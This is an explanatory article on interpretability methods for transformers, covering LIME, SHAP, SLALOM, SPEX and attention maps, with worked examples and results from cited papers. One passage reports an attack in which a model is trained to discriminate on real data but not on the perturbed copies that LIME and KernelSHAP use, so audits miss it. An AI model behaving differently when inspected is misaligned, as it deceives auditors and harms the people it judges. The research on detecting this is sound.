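# Explaining the best-performing AI models with interpretability methods

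## What it means to explain a leading model

Machine-learning models predict an outcome from inputs, such as a disease from a scan, a missed payment from a loan application, or a film's rating from a review. Explainability research, also called interpretability research, develops methods for working out why a trained model gave a particular output. Most of these methods produce post-hoc explanations, which an analyst computes after training for a model that wasn't designed to be readable.

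The need to explain a leading model tends to arise after it has been chosen. A research group or a company trains several models, measures how often each one errs on data held out from training, and picks the most accurate. Then a regulator, a journal's reviewer or a rejected applicant wants to know why the model predicts what it does. For text, and often for images, the most accurate model is now a transformer, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. But researchers developed many of the standard explanation methods with linear models, ensembles of decision trees and convolutional networks in mind.

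A model can be accurate while relying on cues unrelated to its task. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, separates the "what" of a problem, predicting the right label, from the "how", the cues behind the prediction. A car classifier that relies on the highway in the background can label cars on highways correctly but fail when a car is parked in a field.

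### Inside a transformer

Software cuts text into tokens before a transformer processes it. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the example of the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." It becomes 36 tokens if split into characters and only seven if split into words, but splitting by words requires an enormous vocabulary and leaves new words without an entry. Practical systems keep common words whole and split the rest into pieces such as "ing" or "pre".

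The network then gives each token an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (512 numbers in the original transformer). It adds a second list of numbers that encodes the token's position. Without this second list, the network would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same sentence.

Attention comes next, and it is the step that moves information between tokens. From each token's embedding $x_i$ the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ by multiplying with learned matrices. To update token $i$, it scores every token $j$ by the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, scaled by the square root of the vectors' length $d$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that sum to 1, and the result is an average of the values, weighted by the shares:

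$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad s_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The share $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. If the scaled scores of "apple", "best" and "the" in updating "pie" are 2, 1 and 0, and the other tokens are ignored, the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the weight of "apple" to 0.40, although the score of "apple" is unchanged.

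Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such calculations, or heads, side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices, and joined the results. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. A residual connection around each of these two steps adds the step's input to its output, so the layer updates the vector instead of replacing it. Layer normalisation brings the numbers in each vector to a common average and spread, which keeps training stable. The original encoder stacked six of these layers.

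A text classifier needs one answer per text. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, explain that a small final network usually takes the vector of a single token and computes a score for each class. BERT uses the first token, and GPT-2 uses the last. For each token, a mask in GPT-2 and similar models also sets the attention weights of all later tokens to zero. Image transformers work much the same way, with small patches of the picture as tokens.

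In a linear model, the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, and each input's weight stays the same whatever the other inputs are. Anyone can understand the model by reading its weights. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sends the input through a chain of threshold tests to a leaf that holds a number. Nobody can follow a thousand trees at once, but every path is explicit, and an algorithm can count them. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image and combines neighbouring pixels using weights fixed during training, so distant regions influence each other only after several layers. Attention connects all pairs of tokens in one layer, except those a mask excludes, and recomputes the weights for each new input, so a token such as "apple" has no fixed weight to look up.

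### Scoring the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) observes that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex model needs a simpler approximation to explain it. The most common approximation is an attribution, which scores each input (a word, a pixel, a table column) by how much it contributed to one output. The explanation is additive if the scores plus a constant sum to the output.

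LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, builds an attribution by experiment:

1. Take the text in question and make many copies, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the target model, the one whose behaviour needs explaining, on every copy and record its output.
3. Give copies close to the original more weight than copies far from it.
4. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, with the presence or absence of each word as its inputs and a cap on how many words it may use.

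The explanation consists of the linear model's coefficients, which hold only for that text and close variants of it. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. The LIME paper points out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of patches cannot explain why, because the tone is in all of them.

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's framework, scores each input by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. An input's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders of adding the inputs. For example, a model with two inputs, A and B, might output 0.20 with neither, 0.50 with A alone, 0.30 with B alone, and 0.80 with both.

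| Order of adding | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two averages sum to 0.60, the full difference between 0.80 and 0.20. A alone adds 0.30 and B alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 arises only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) tested whether people find such a split natural. They showed 34 participants a small tree in which fever and cough together raise a patient's risk score from 20 to 80, and the most common answer was to divide the 60 points equally.

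For $M$ inputs the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any set of inputs without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output with only the inputs in $S$ present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$; with two inputs it is always one half. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once $v$ is fixed, no other additive explanation has all of three properties. The scores and the constant sum to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first or the third.

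The formula does not specify what it means for an input to be absent. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to choose a reference value to replace it, such as a zero, an average, a draw from the data, or a blank token. That choice can change the explanation. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a model multiplies its two inputs, which both equal 1. With a reference point of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit, but with (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. Both answers are valid, so a report that omits the reference point is incomplete. The survey also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction stayed below 0.5.

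### Methods that fit any model, and methods that do not

Some attribution methods are model-agnostic: they work from inputs and outputs alone. Others depend on the internals of one type of model.

| Method | What the analyst must have | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs for altered inputs | Any model |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs for altered inputs | Any model |
| TreeSHAP | The tests and leaves of every tree | Tree ensembles |
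| Gradient methods | Derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs | Differentiable models, transformers included |
| Relevance propagation | Weights and activations of every layer, and a rule for each type of layer | Neural networks for which such rules exist |

KernelSHAP runs the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. A copy that keeps $s$ of the $M$ inputs gets the weight $(M-1)/\bigl[\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)\bigr]$, which is largest when the copy keeps almost none of the inputs or almost all of them. The regression returns the exact Shapley values when it uses every possible copy. There are $2^M$ copies, which is over a million for 20 inputs, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of them and returns an estimate.

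TreeSHAP avoids the sampling by using the structure of trees. As it descends a tree, it tracks the proportion of all possible subsets of inputs that would end up in each branch, so it handles every subset in a single pass. Lundberg and colleagues report that it explains a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. The method can't be applied to a transformer, which has no branches or leaves.

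Gradient methods start from the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which can mislead when the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $1-e^{-5x}$. It rises by 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, but its slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034, so an analyst who looked only at the slope would dismiss the input. Integrated gradients, a widely used remedy, averages the slope along the path from a reference point to the input and recovers the full 0.993. Relevance propagation passes the output score back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs by fixed rules.

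When applied papers claim that SHAP cannot be used on a given model, the claim is often true only of TreeSHAP. Lundberg and colleagues built TreeSHAP into XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular tree libraries, and it is probably the only form of SHAP that many practitioners have encountered. KernelSHAP works on any model that returns a number, including transformers and hosted commercial models.

There are better reasons to hesitate over attribution. One is the computation it takes, since the model must run again on every altered copy of the input. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that SHAP and gradient methods may need too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters. Another reason is that LIME and SHAP describe a model as an additive function of its tokens, which Leemann and colleagues prove common transformer designs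 cannot represent, apart from trivial cases. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models "largely an open problem", partly because the same prompt can yield different texts and partly because nobody has settled whether to score tokens, phrases or documents. These are objections to how well attribution would work, and an author who holds them should present them that way.

### Matching the output, matching the process

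Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the target model's outputs on stated inputs. It can be measured by using the explanation to predict the model's output when certain words are deleted, then deleting them and comparing the actual output with the prediction. The inputs must be stated because an explanation can match the model on some inputs but not others. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which researchers trained a model to discriminate on real data but not on the unnatural copies that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations showed no sign of discrimination.

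Faithfulness is the stricter standard. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Matching a model's outputs is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful. For example, one program finds the largest number in a list by sorting the list and taking the last entry, while another scans the list and stores the largest number so far. Both programs give the same output for every list, but a description of the first is a false account of how the second works.

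Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct answers, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. They therefore advise against using human judgement to test faithfulness. A common alternative is to erase the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same tests to models that are interpretable by design. Since they expect no method to be completely faithful, they call for measuring how faithful a method is on particular tasks and kinds of input.

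### The model or the data

An explanation of a model can also reflect patterns in the data that the model doesn't use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear model trained on survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Its inputs included age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The paper compares two ways of computing Shapley values for this model. The interventional version fills in absent inputs without regard to the ones present, and it gave body mass index a score of zero. The observational version, also called conditional, fills them in with values that usually accompany the known ones. It gave body mass index some of the credit because heavier people tend to have wider waists, even though the model never received body mass index as an input.

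The choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. For a bank's loan model, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster, so it was more useful for an applicant who wants a different decision. In a second experiment, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of those 40 genes because it spread credit over genes that vary together, while the fitted model had picked out only a few of them. Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version for most work that aims to explain the model itself, although it requires the model to process combinations of inputs that never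 occur in reality. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

Neither version identifies real-world causes. The leukaemia experiment's designers could count true genes only because they had written the causes into the simulation.

### Explaining a stand-in

When the most accurate model is slow, closed or hard to interpret, analysts often explain another model, called a proxy model, in its place. How much they can learn about the target model this way depends on how the two models are connected.

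A surrogate is a proxy that an analyst fits to the target model's outputs. LIME's linear model is a surrogate for the target's behavior near one input, while a decision tree trained to reproduce a transformer's scores on a whole dataset is a surrogate for the transformer as a whole. A surrogate's fidelity is easy to report because the surrogate is fitted to the target's outputs. A tree that agrees with the transformer on 95% of cases is wrong about the other 5%, and it may compute its answers differently from the transformer even where they agree.

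A separately trained proxy learns from the original labels, not from the target model. It is typically the runner-up in the accuracy comparison, such as a random forest, for which convenient tools already exist. Similar accuracy is weak evidence that it behaves like the winner. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases if their errors don't overlap. Even where they agree, they may rely on different columns from a correlated group, so the forest's most important column could be one that the transformer does not use. The forest may still be informative about the data, but it cannot show why the transformer turned down a particular applicant.

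Some leading models are ensembles that average the outputs of several components, and an analyst may explain only the component that is easiest to handle. Shapley values are linear in the model, so a column's score in the ensemble is the weighted average of its scores in the components, provided the analyst treats absent inputs the same way in each. For example, if two components count equally and a column scores 0.40 in one and −0.10 in the other, its score in the ensemble is 0.15. Reporting only the 0.40 would overstate the column's score in the ensemble by 0.25.

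A replacement model stays closest to the target model. It keeps some of the target's components and replaces some of its internal layers with interpretable parts, so an analyst can follow intermediate steps that a surrogate does not represent. The interpretable parts can still match the original layers' outputs through a different computation. To check for this, researchers have to intervene on the target model itself.

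## SHAP and LIME on language transformers

LIME and KernelSHAP work on any text transformer, but both summarise the model as a sum with one term per word. Leemann and colleagues argue that this is the wrong form, based on a proof and experiments on small language models. They propose an explanation that instead gives each word two scores.

### Why repeating a word changes nothing

A classifier that reads film reviews can output log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a review is positive to the probability that it is negative. Log odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50% that the review is positive, and log odds of 1.5 to about 82%. An additive model gives every word a weight and adds the weights to a constant. If "perfect" weighs 1.5 and the constant is zero, the review "perfect" scores 1.5, "perfect perfect" scores 3.0, and each further copy adds 1.5.

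The proof runs such reviews through a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no positional embeddings:

1. Every copy of "perfect" has the same embedding, and therefore the same query, key and value.
2. The score between any two copies is the same number, and the softmax function turns $k$ equal scores into $k$ attention weights of $1/k$.
3. The attention output is a weighted average of $k$ identical value vectors $v$, which is $v$ itself: $\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,v=v$.
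4. The rest of the network receives this average and the embedding of the token from which the classifier computes its answer. That token is also "perfect". Neither input depends on $k$, so the log odds are the same for one copy as for fifty.

The additive model's output must grow with each copy, so the two cannot be the same function. The argument also covers additive models that give a word different weights in different positions, as long as some word has a non-zero weight somewhere after the first position. It still holds with several heads, because each head averages its own identical vectors. With several layers, every position leaves the first layer with the same vector regardless of the text's length, so the same argument applies to the second layer. The mask in GPT-2 only means that the token in position $i$ averages $i$ copies instead of $k$.

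No set of word weights reproduces a transformer's output on every text, except in the trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

### From the proof to real models

Real transformers do have positional embeddings, which reveal how long a text is. A network could then recover the sum by multiplying the average by the number of words. Leemann and colleagues consider this impossible in practice, because the feed-forward layers would have to undo the softmax function for every possible text. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a limit of 1,024 tokens per text allow more than $10^{4500}$ texts. A two-layer network can represent a number of input-output pairs that grows only a little faster than the product of its layer widths, which is about 2.4 million for BERT.

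This is a plausibility argument, not a second proof. It limits how many unrelated pairs a network can memorise, but multiplying an average by a length is a regular operation that needs no memorising. The proof also treats the special token that BERT places before every text as an ordinary word. In practice, that token differs from the others in a review made of $k$ copies of "perfect". If all scores are equal, its attention weight is $1/(k+1)$, so later layers receive information about $k$. For the models people use, the claim therefore depends on experiments.

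The main experiment used artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule. Each of the ten words in the vocabulary had a fixed weight. "Perfect", "best" and "good" had weights of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.6; "worst", "bad" and "ok" had weights of −1.5, −1.0 and −0.6; and "the", "we", "movie" and "watch" had zero weight. Texts averaged 15 words. Leemann and colleagues summed the weights in each text, converted the sum into a probability and drew the label at random with that probability. They trained several models on these texts, then tested the models on "perfect" repeated a growing number of times. Small fully connected networks with ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero, learned the rule with some error. BERT-type models and GPT-2 gave almost the same output for any number of copies, and adding layers made no difference.

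An additive description fails for one of the BERT models, which has four layers. Its output was 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", so an additive model must give "perfect" a weight of zero in the second position. The output for "worst" was −2.6, so the additive model must also predict −2.6 for "worst perfect". BERT's actual output was 0.0, roughly the average of the outputs for the two words.

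Leemann and colleagues also computed KernelSHAP scores for the repeated texts. Under the labelling rule, every copy of "perfect" should score 1.5, and the scores for a fully connected network came close. The scores for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones, as expected when more copies share a fixed total. These scores describe the models correctly, since a tenth "perfect" adds almost nothing to their output. But they mislead a researcher who reads them as measuring the rule behind the labels, for instance in drug discovery, where people train a model to learn about the data.

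Texts that repeat a single word hardly ever occurred in the training data, so this test mostly measures how models extrapolate. A test on ordinary texts is also needed, and Leemann and colleagues ran one that included their own alternative.

### Two scores per word

The alternative is SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. Like LIME's linear model, it is a surrogate, but it computes a weighted average instead of a sum:

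$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

Here $F(t)$ is the log odds for text $t$. The value $v$ of a word is the log odds it would produce as the only word in the text. Its importance $s$ determines how much of the average it takes up when other words are present. Suppose "good" has value 2 and importance 1, and "the" has value 0.5 and importance −1. Together they receive shares of 0.88 and 0.12:

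| Text | SLALOM's output | Sum of the values |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| "the" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "the good" | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| "good good" | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Adding "the" to "good" lowers the output by 0.18, even though "the" has a positive value, because "the" gets 12% of the weight in an average that would otherwise include only "good", which has a higher value.

If a model follows the formula exactly, an analyst can calculate both scores for a vocabulary of $n$ words from $2n-1$ queries, although the overall level of the importances stays arbitrary. One-word texts give the values, and pairs of words then give the importances. For example, if "good" alone outputs 2.00, another word alone outputs 0.50, and the two together output 1.82, the share of "good" is (1.82 − 0.50)/(2.00 − 0.50), or 0.88, which corresponds to a difference of 2 in importance. This calculation is numerically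 unstable on real models, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to thousands of outputs instead. A fast version of SLALOM is fitted to random pairs of words from the text, and a slower version, designed for fidelity, is fitted to copies of the text with up to five tokens deleted.

On 10,000 new artificial texts, SLALOM described the trained transformers better than a linear model did, though the margin varied widely. For a two-layer BERT, the mean squared error was 0.28 with the linear model and 0.10 with SLALOM. For a twelve-layer GPT-2, the errors were 0.26 and 0.20. So the additive description is worse on ordinary texts too, though only slightly for some models.

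The tests on real data used film reviews from IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp, with cut-down versions of BERT, DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) and GPT-2. To measure fidelity, Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens from each review and checked how well each method predicted the change in output. The slower version of SLALOM had up to 70% less error than the closest competitor, a form of relevance propagation adapted to transformers. LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation had similar errors, all well above SLALOM's, which may mark the limit of what one additive score per token can achieve. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) identifies the softmax function as a major source of error in relevance propagation. Part of SLALOM's lead may come from training on copies that lack a few tokens each, like the test copies. KernelSHAP, by contrast, also learns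 from copies with almost every word missing.

SLALOM can help an analyst find weaknesses in a model. In a case study of a BERT review classifier, Leemann and colleagues looked for words with high importance and strongly negative value. Besides obviously negative words, they found "somehow", "maybe", "however" and "surprised". They then made four small edits to a review, such as adding some of these words, which changed its classification from positive to negative but left its meaning essentially the same.

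### Ranking words and predicting changes

Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores. In a deletion test, the researcher removes the highest-scoring words first and records how fast the output falls. In an insertion test, the researcher starts with no words, adds the highest-scoring ones first and records how soon the output approaches its original level. Leemann and colleagues summarise each test as an area, averaged here over the three models. The SLALOM results are for its slower version, with its two scores combined into one.

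| Method | Insertion, IMDB (lower is better) | Deletion, IMDB (higher is better) | Deletion, Yelp (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.032 | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM | 0.032 | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.094 | 0.731 | 0.663 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.502 | 0.172 | 0.247 |

A caption in the paper labels the first column "deletion", but the text and appendix identify it as the insertion test. SHAP does as well as SLALOM on film reviews and clearly better on restaurant reviews, where even the faster version of SLALOM scores only 0.801. LIME's low average on film reviews comes mainly from GPT-2, for which it scored 0.479 on deletion, against 0.875 for BERT. But SHAP is slower. With 5,000 altered copies per review, it took 11.6 seconds to produce an explanation, compared with 3.9 for LIME, 2.0 for the faster SLALOM and 0.02 for relevance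 propagation.

A method that models transformers as sums can therefore rank words very well and still predict changes in the output badly. In the example of "the good", suppose that the empty text scores 0. If "good" comes first, it adds 2.00 and "the" then adds −0.18. If "the" comes first, it adds 0.50 and "good" then adds 1.32. The Shapley values are the averages, 1.66 for "good" and 0.16 for "the", which sum to 1.82. The ranking is sensible, but a reader who subtracts 0.16 to predict the effect of deleting "the" expects the output to fall from 1.82 to 1.66, when it actually rises to 2.00.

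Shapley values are defined for any function that has an output for every subset of its inputs, so the non-additivity proof does not make them invalid for transformers. But their definition does not guarantee that partial sums match the model's outputs for texts with some words removed.

SLALOM's single combined score has a similar weakness. Leemann and colleagues derive this score, the product $v\,e^{s}$, from the rate at which the output changes as a word fades in or out. That rate is $\alpha\,(v-F)$, where $F$ is the output for the whole text. Because the product omits $F$, it can have the opposite sign from the rate. For "the" in the example, the rate is −0.16 and the product is +0.18. An analyst predicting the effect of an edit would do better to put both scores, $v$ and $s$, into the full formula.

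The way the analyst removes words also affects how additive a transformer looks. The proof compares texts of different lengths, whereas many SHAP analyses replace each removed word with a placeholder, which keeps the length fixed. If all tokens had equal importance in SLALOM's formula, replacing a word with a placeholder would change the average by the same amount regardless of the other words, and the additive explanation would be exact. The error grows as the importances become more unequal.

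*Shapley in Context* (2026) takes a more favourable view of Shapley values for language models. It studies financial text and proves that Shapley values satisfy a set of axioms drawn from financial knowledge when absent inputs are replaced with a fixed baseline. The axioms cover the relative importance of features within one model and the importance of one feature across models. The paper concludes that these Shapley values are a reliable tool. This fits the deletion results, since SHAP compares importance well. However, satisfying the axioms does not show that the scores predict an output after several words change.

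Günther and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic result that doesn't involve attention. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), they ask what an auditor learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. They define an explanation as informative if the functions compatible with both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex set than those compatible with the prediction alone. By this definition, SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow trees. SHAP is easiest to compute for trees, so even exact scores can be uninformative. The theorems concern tabular data and explanations of single predictions. To make an explanation informative, Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust the model is, or certify that the explanation holds throughout a region around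 the input.

Sampling also makes the scores unstable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that the set of top-scoring tokens for a text varies significantly with the random seed. It proposes training a second model to predict the Shapley values directly, without querying the target model again for each new text. This makes the scores more stable and requires much less computation, but the second model introduces another approximation.

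### Scoring groups of words

Because SLALOM uses a weighted average, its result can't lie outside the range of the values that go into it, so two words that are negative alone can never make a positive phrase. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover the meaning of phrases and clauses. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a phrase, "never fails", in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the classifier's score from positive to negative. Methods with one score per word assign positive contributions to both "never" and "fails" and miss that the effect comes from the pair.

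In an idealised version, the output is +1 when both words are present or both are masked, and −1 when only one is present. Starting with both masked, adding the first word lowers the output by 2 and adding the second raises it by 2. This happens in either order, so each word's Shapley value averages to zero. The values correctly sum to the difference between the outputs with both words and with neither, which is also zero, but they wrongly suggest that neither word matters. A single score for the pair reproduces all four outputs if its sign flips with each masked word.

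SPEX generalises this. If $S$ is the set of masked words, any model's output can be written as

$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

where $T$ runs over all groups of words and $F(T)$ is the strength of group $T$. This is a Fourier transform for functions of yes-or-no inputs. An additive explanation keeps only the constant and the groups of one word. Keeping everything is hopeless, since a text of 100 words has about 79 million groups of up to five.

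SPEX relies on the observation that only a few groups matter for any one text. It chooses its masking patterns with an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message sent over a noisy line. Each influential group leaves a recognisable signature in the model's outputs, and a decoding algorithm identifies the groups from these signatures. The method can fail if a model's output depends on very many groups at once. Generated text has no class score, so SPEX uses the probability that the model assigns to its original answer when parts of the prompt are masked.

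Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT on film reviews and with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model, on two question-answering datasets. They used $R^2$ to measure how well each explanation predicted the model's outputs for 10,000 random maskings of each input. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than the average output. It measures fidelity, though they call it faithfulness. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that give each word a single score.

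The cost is high, at around 20,000 queries for an input with 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced it about tenfold. They noticed that influential groups tend to contain smaller influential groups: for the strongest interactions in their samples, more than 80% of the subsets with one word fewer were also among the strongest. Boosted decision trees, which build up an answer one split at a time, learn patterns of this kind easily. ProxySPEX therefore works in three steps:

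1. Mask random parts of the input and record the language model's output each time.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from which parts were present.
3. Convert the trees into group strengths $F(T)$ and keep the strongest, of which about 200 are enough.

Unlike LIME's linear surrogate, the trees can represent interactions. Shapley values and most other common scores follow from the group strengths by simple formulas.

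As a baseline, Butler and colleagues used the LASSO, a form of linear regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. ProxySPEX predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries because the LASSO soon stopped improving. Citing the earlier SPEX experiments, they also report that SHAP can have an $R^2$ below zero on this test, which means it predicts less accurately than always guessing the average output. The LASSO is additive too, so additivity alone can't explain SHAP's poor result. A regression fitted to predict the model's outputs on randomly masked texts gives different scores from one fitted to recover Shapley values.

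Additive surrogates are still used. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits a LASSO to a language model's outputs to find which sources in a prompt led to an answer. It uses LASSO because a model often relies on only a few sources for a given passage, in which case the regression needs fewer queries than there are sources.

Scores for groups of words can suggest explanations that scores for single words do not. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a trolley puzzle in which the trolley rolls away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model was asked whether it is true or false that one should not pull it, and wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences, together with "pulling" and "lever", jointly pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which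 suggests that it was responding to the well-known original puzzle. This hypothesis is reasonable, but masking experiments on one prompt don't establish it. Rewriting the puzzle without its familiar vocabulary would be a better test.

On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several articles, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary than rival interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) considers this weak support because the annotators listed the sentences without saying how they combine. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. Agreement with human annotators is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model.

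There is less evidence from larger models. Leemann and colleagues applied SLALOM to BLOOM, a model with 7.1 billion parameters, and found that its scores predicted which words human readers had marked as relevant about as well as they did for BERT. They also highlighted words for GPT-4-turbo and a GPT-4o model, but warned that they could give no guarantees for models of unknown structure. The language models in the ProxySPEX comparison had 8 billion parameters or fewer. All of these models are well behind the leading models of 2026, and the results do not show whether a much larger model's answers still depend on few enough groups of words for SPEX to find them.

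### Texts with words missing

All these methods learn from altered texts. LIME and SLALOM delete words, which leaves broken sentences, while SPEX replaces words with a placeholder for unknown words. A classifier trained only on complete reviews was not trained to handle either change, so an explanation may partly describe how the model reacts to the alterations. The attack that Sarpong and Commey describe exploits this difference between complete and altered texts.

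Experiments differ greatly in how many words they remove. If each word of a 300-word review has an even chance of being masked, a typical copy loses about 150 words, and almost no copy loses fewer than 120. We learn little from a high $R^2$ on such copies about what happens when an editor changes three words. The fidelity test of Leemann and colleagues makes at most ten deletions, so its copies stay much closer to the original review. Results from the two kinds of test are not comparable, so a report of fidelity should state how many words the analyst removed and how.

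Deletion tests have the same problem. When the output falls after a deletion, the model may have lost relevant information, or it may be reacting to a text unlike any it has processed. Deleting the same number of random words is a useful comparison, since those texts are damaged too. But unnatural inputs do not always ruin an explanation. The faster version of SLALOM learns only from two-word fragments, which resemble no real review, yet its rankings still performed well on complete reviews.

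Analysts can limit the damage by removing larger units. On HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues masked whole sentences, which left the others intact. *Shapley in Context* also recommends grouping features, though to save computation. Grouping makes the explanation coarser, so it can identify the sentence that mattered but not the word. For a short text, an analyst can also check a finding by making natural edits and comparing the model's outputs for complete sentences. For example, the analyst can replace "never fails to impress" with "always impresses" and with "fails to impress".

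## Attention maps and relevance propagation in transformers

An attention map shades each word or image patch by the attention weight it receives from the token used for classification. A transformer already computes these weights for every prediction, but they don't fully explain it, because a token's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight. Suppose a head gives "the" a weight of 0.9 and "awful" a weight of 0.1, and their values for a feature that the classifier uses are 0.1 and 5. The attention map highlights "the", even though "the" contributes 0.09 to the weighted average and "awful" contributes 0.50.

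### Attention rollout and the dispute over attention

A map from one layer also omits what the tokens exchanged in earlier layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), multiplies the maps of all $L$ layers:

$$\text{rollout}=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)},\qquad \hat A^{(l)}=I+\bar A^{(l)}$$

Here $\bar A^{(l)}$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over the heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. The product sums the contributions of all paths from an input token to the classifier's token. If the classifier's token gives "good" a weight of 0.4 in the last layer, and "good" gives "not" a weight of 0.5 in the layer below, this path adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the score of "not".

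Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that rollout produces one map per input, whatever the class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gets the same map for "dog" as for "cat". Rollout also cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, because attention weights are never negative.

Researchers were already arguing about attention weights before rollout appeared. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that the weights in text classifiers often correlated only weakly with gradient scores and with the effect of deleting a word. They could also often find, for a given text, very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if other weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights are not the reason for it.

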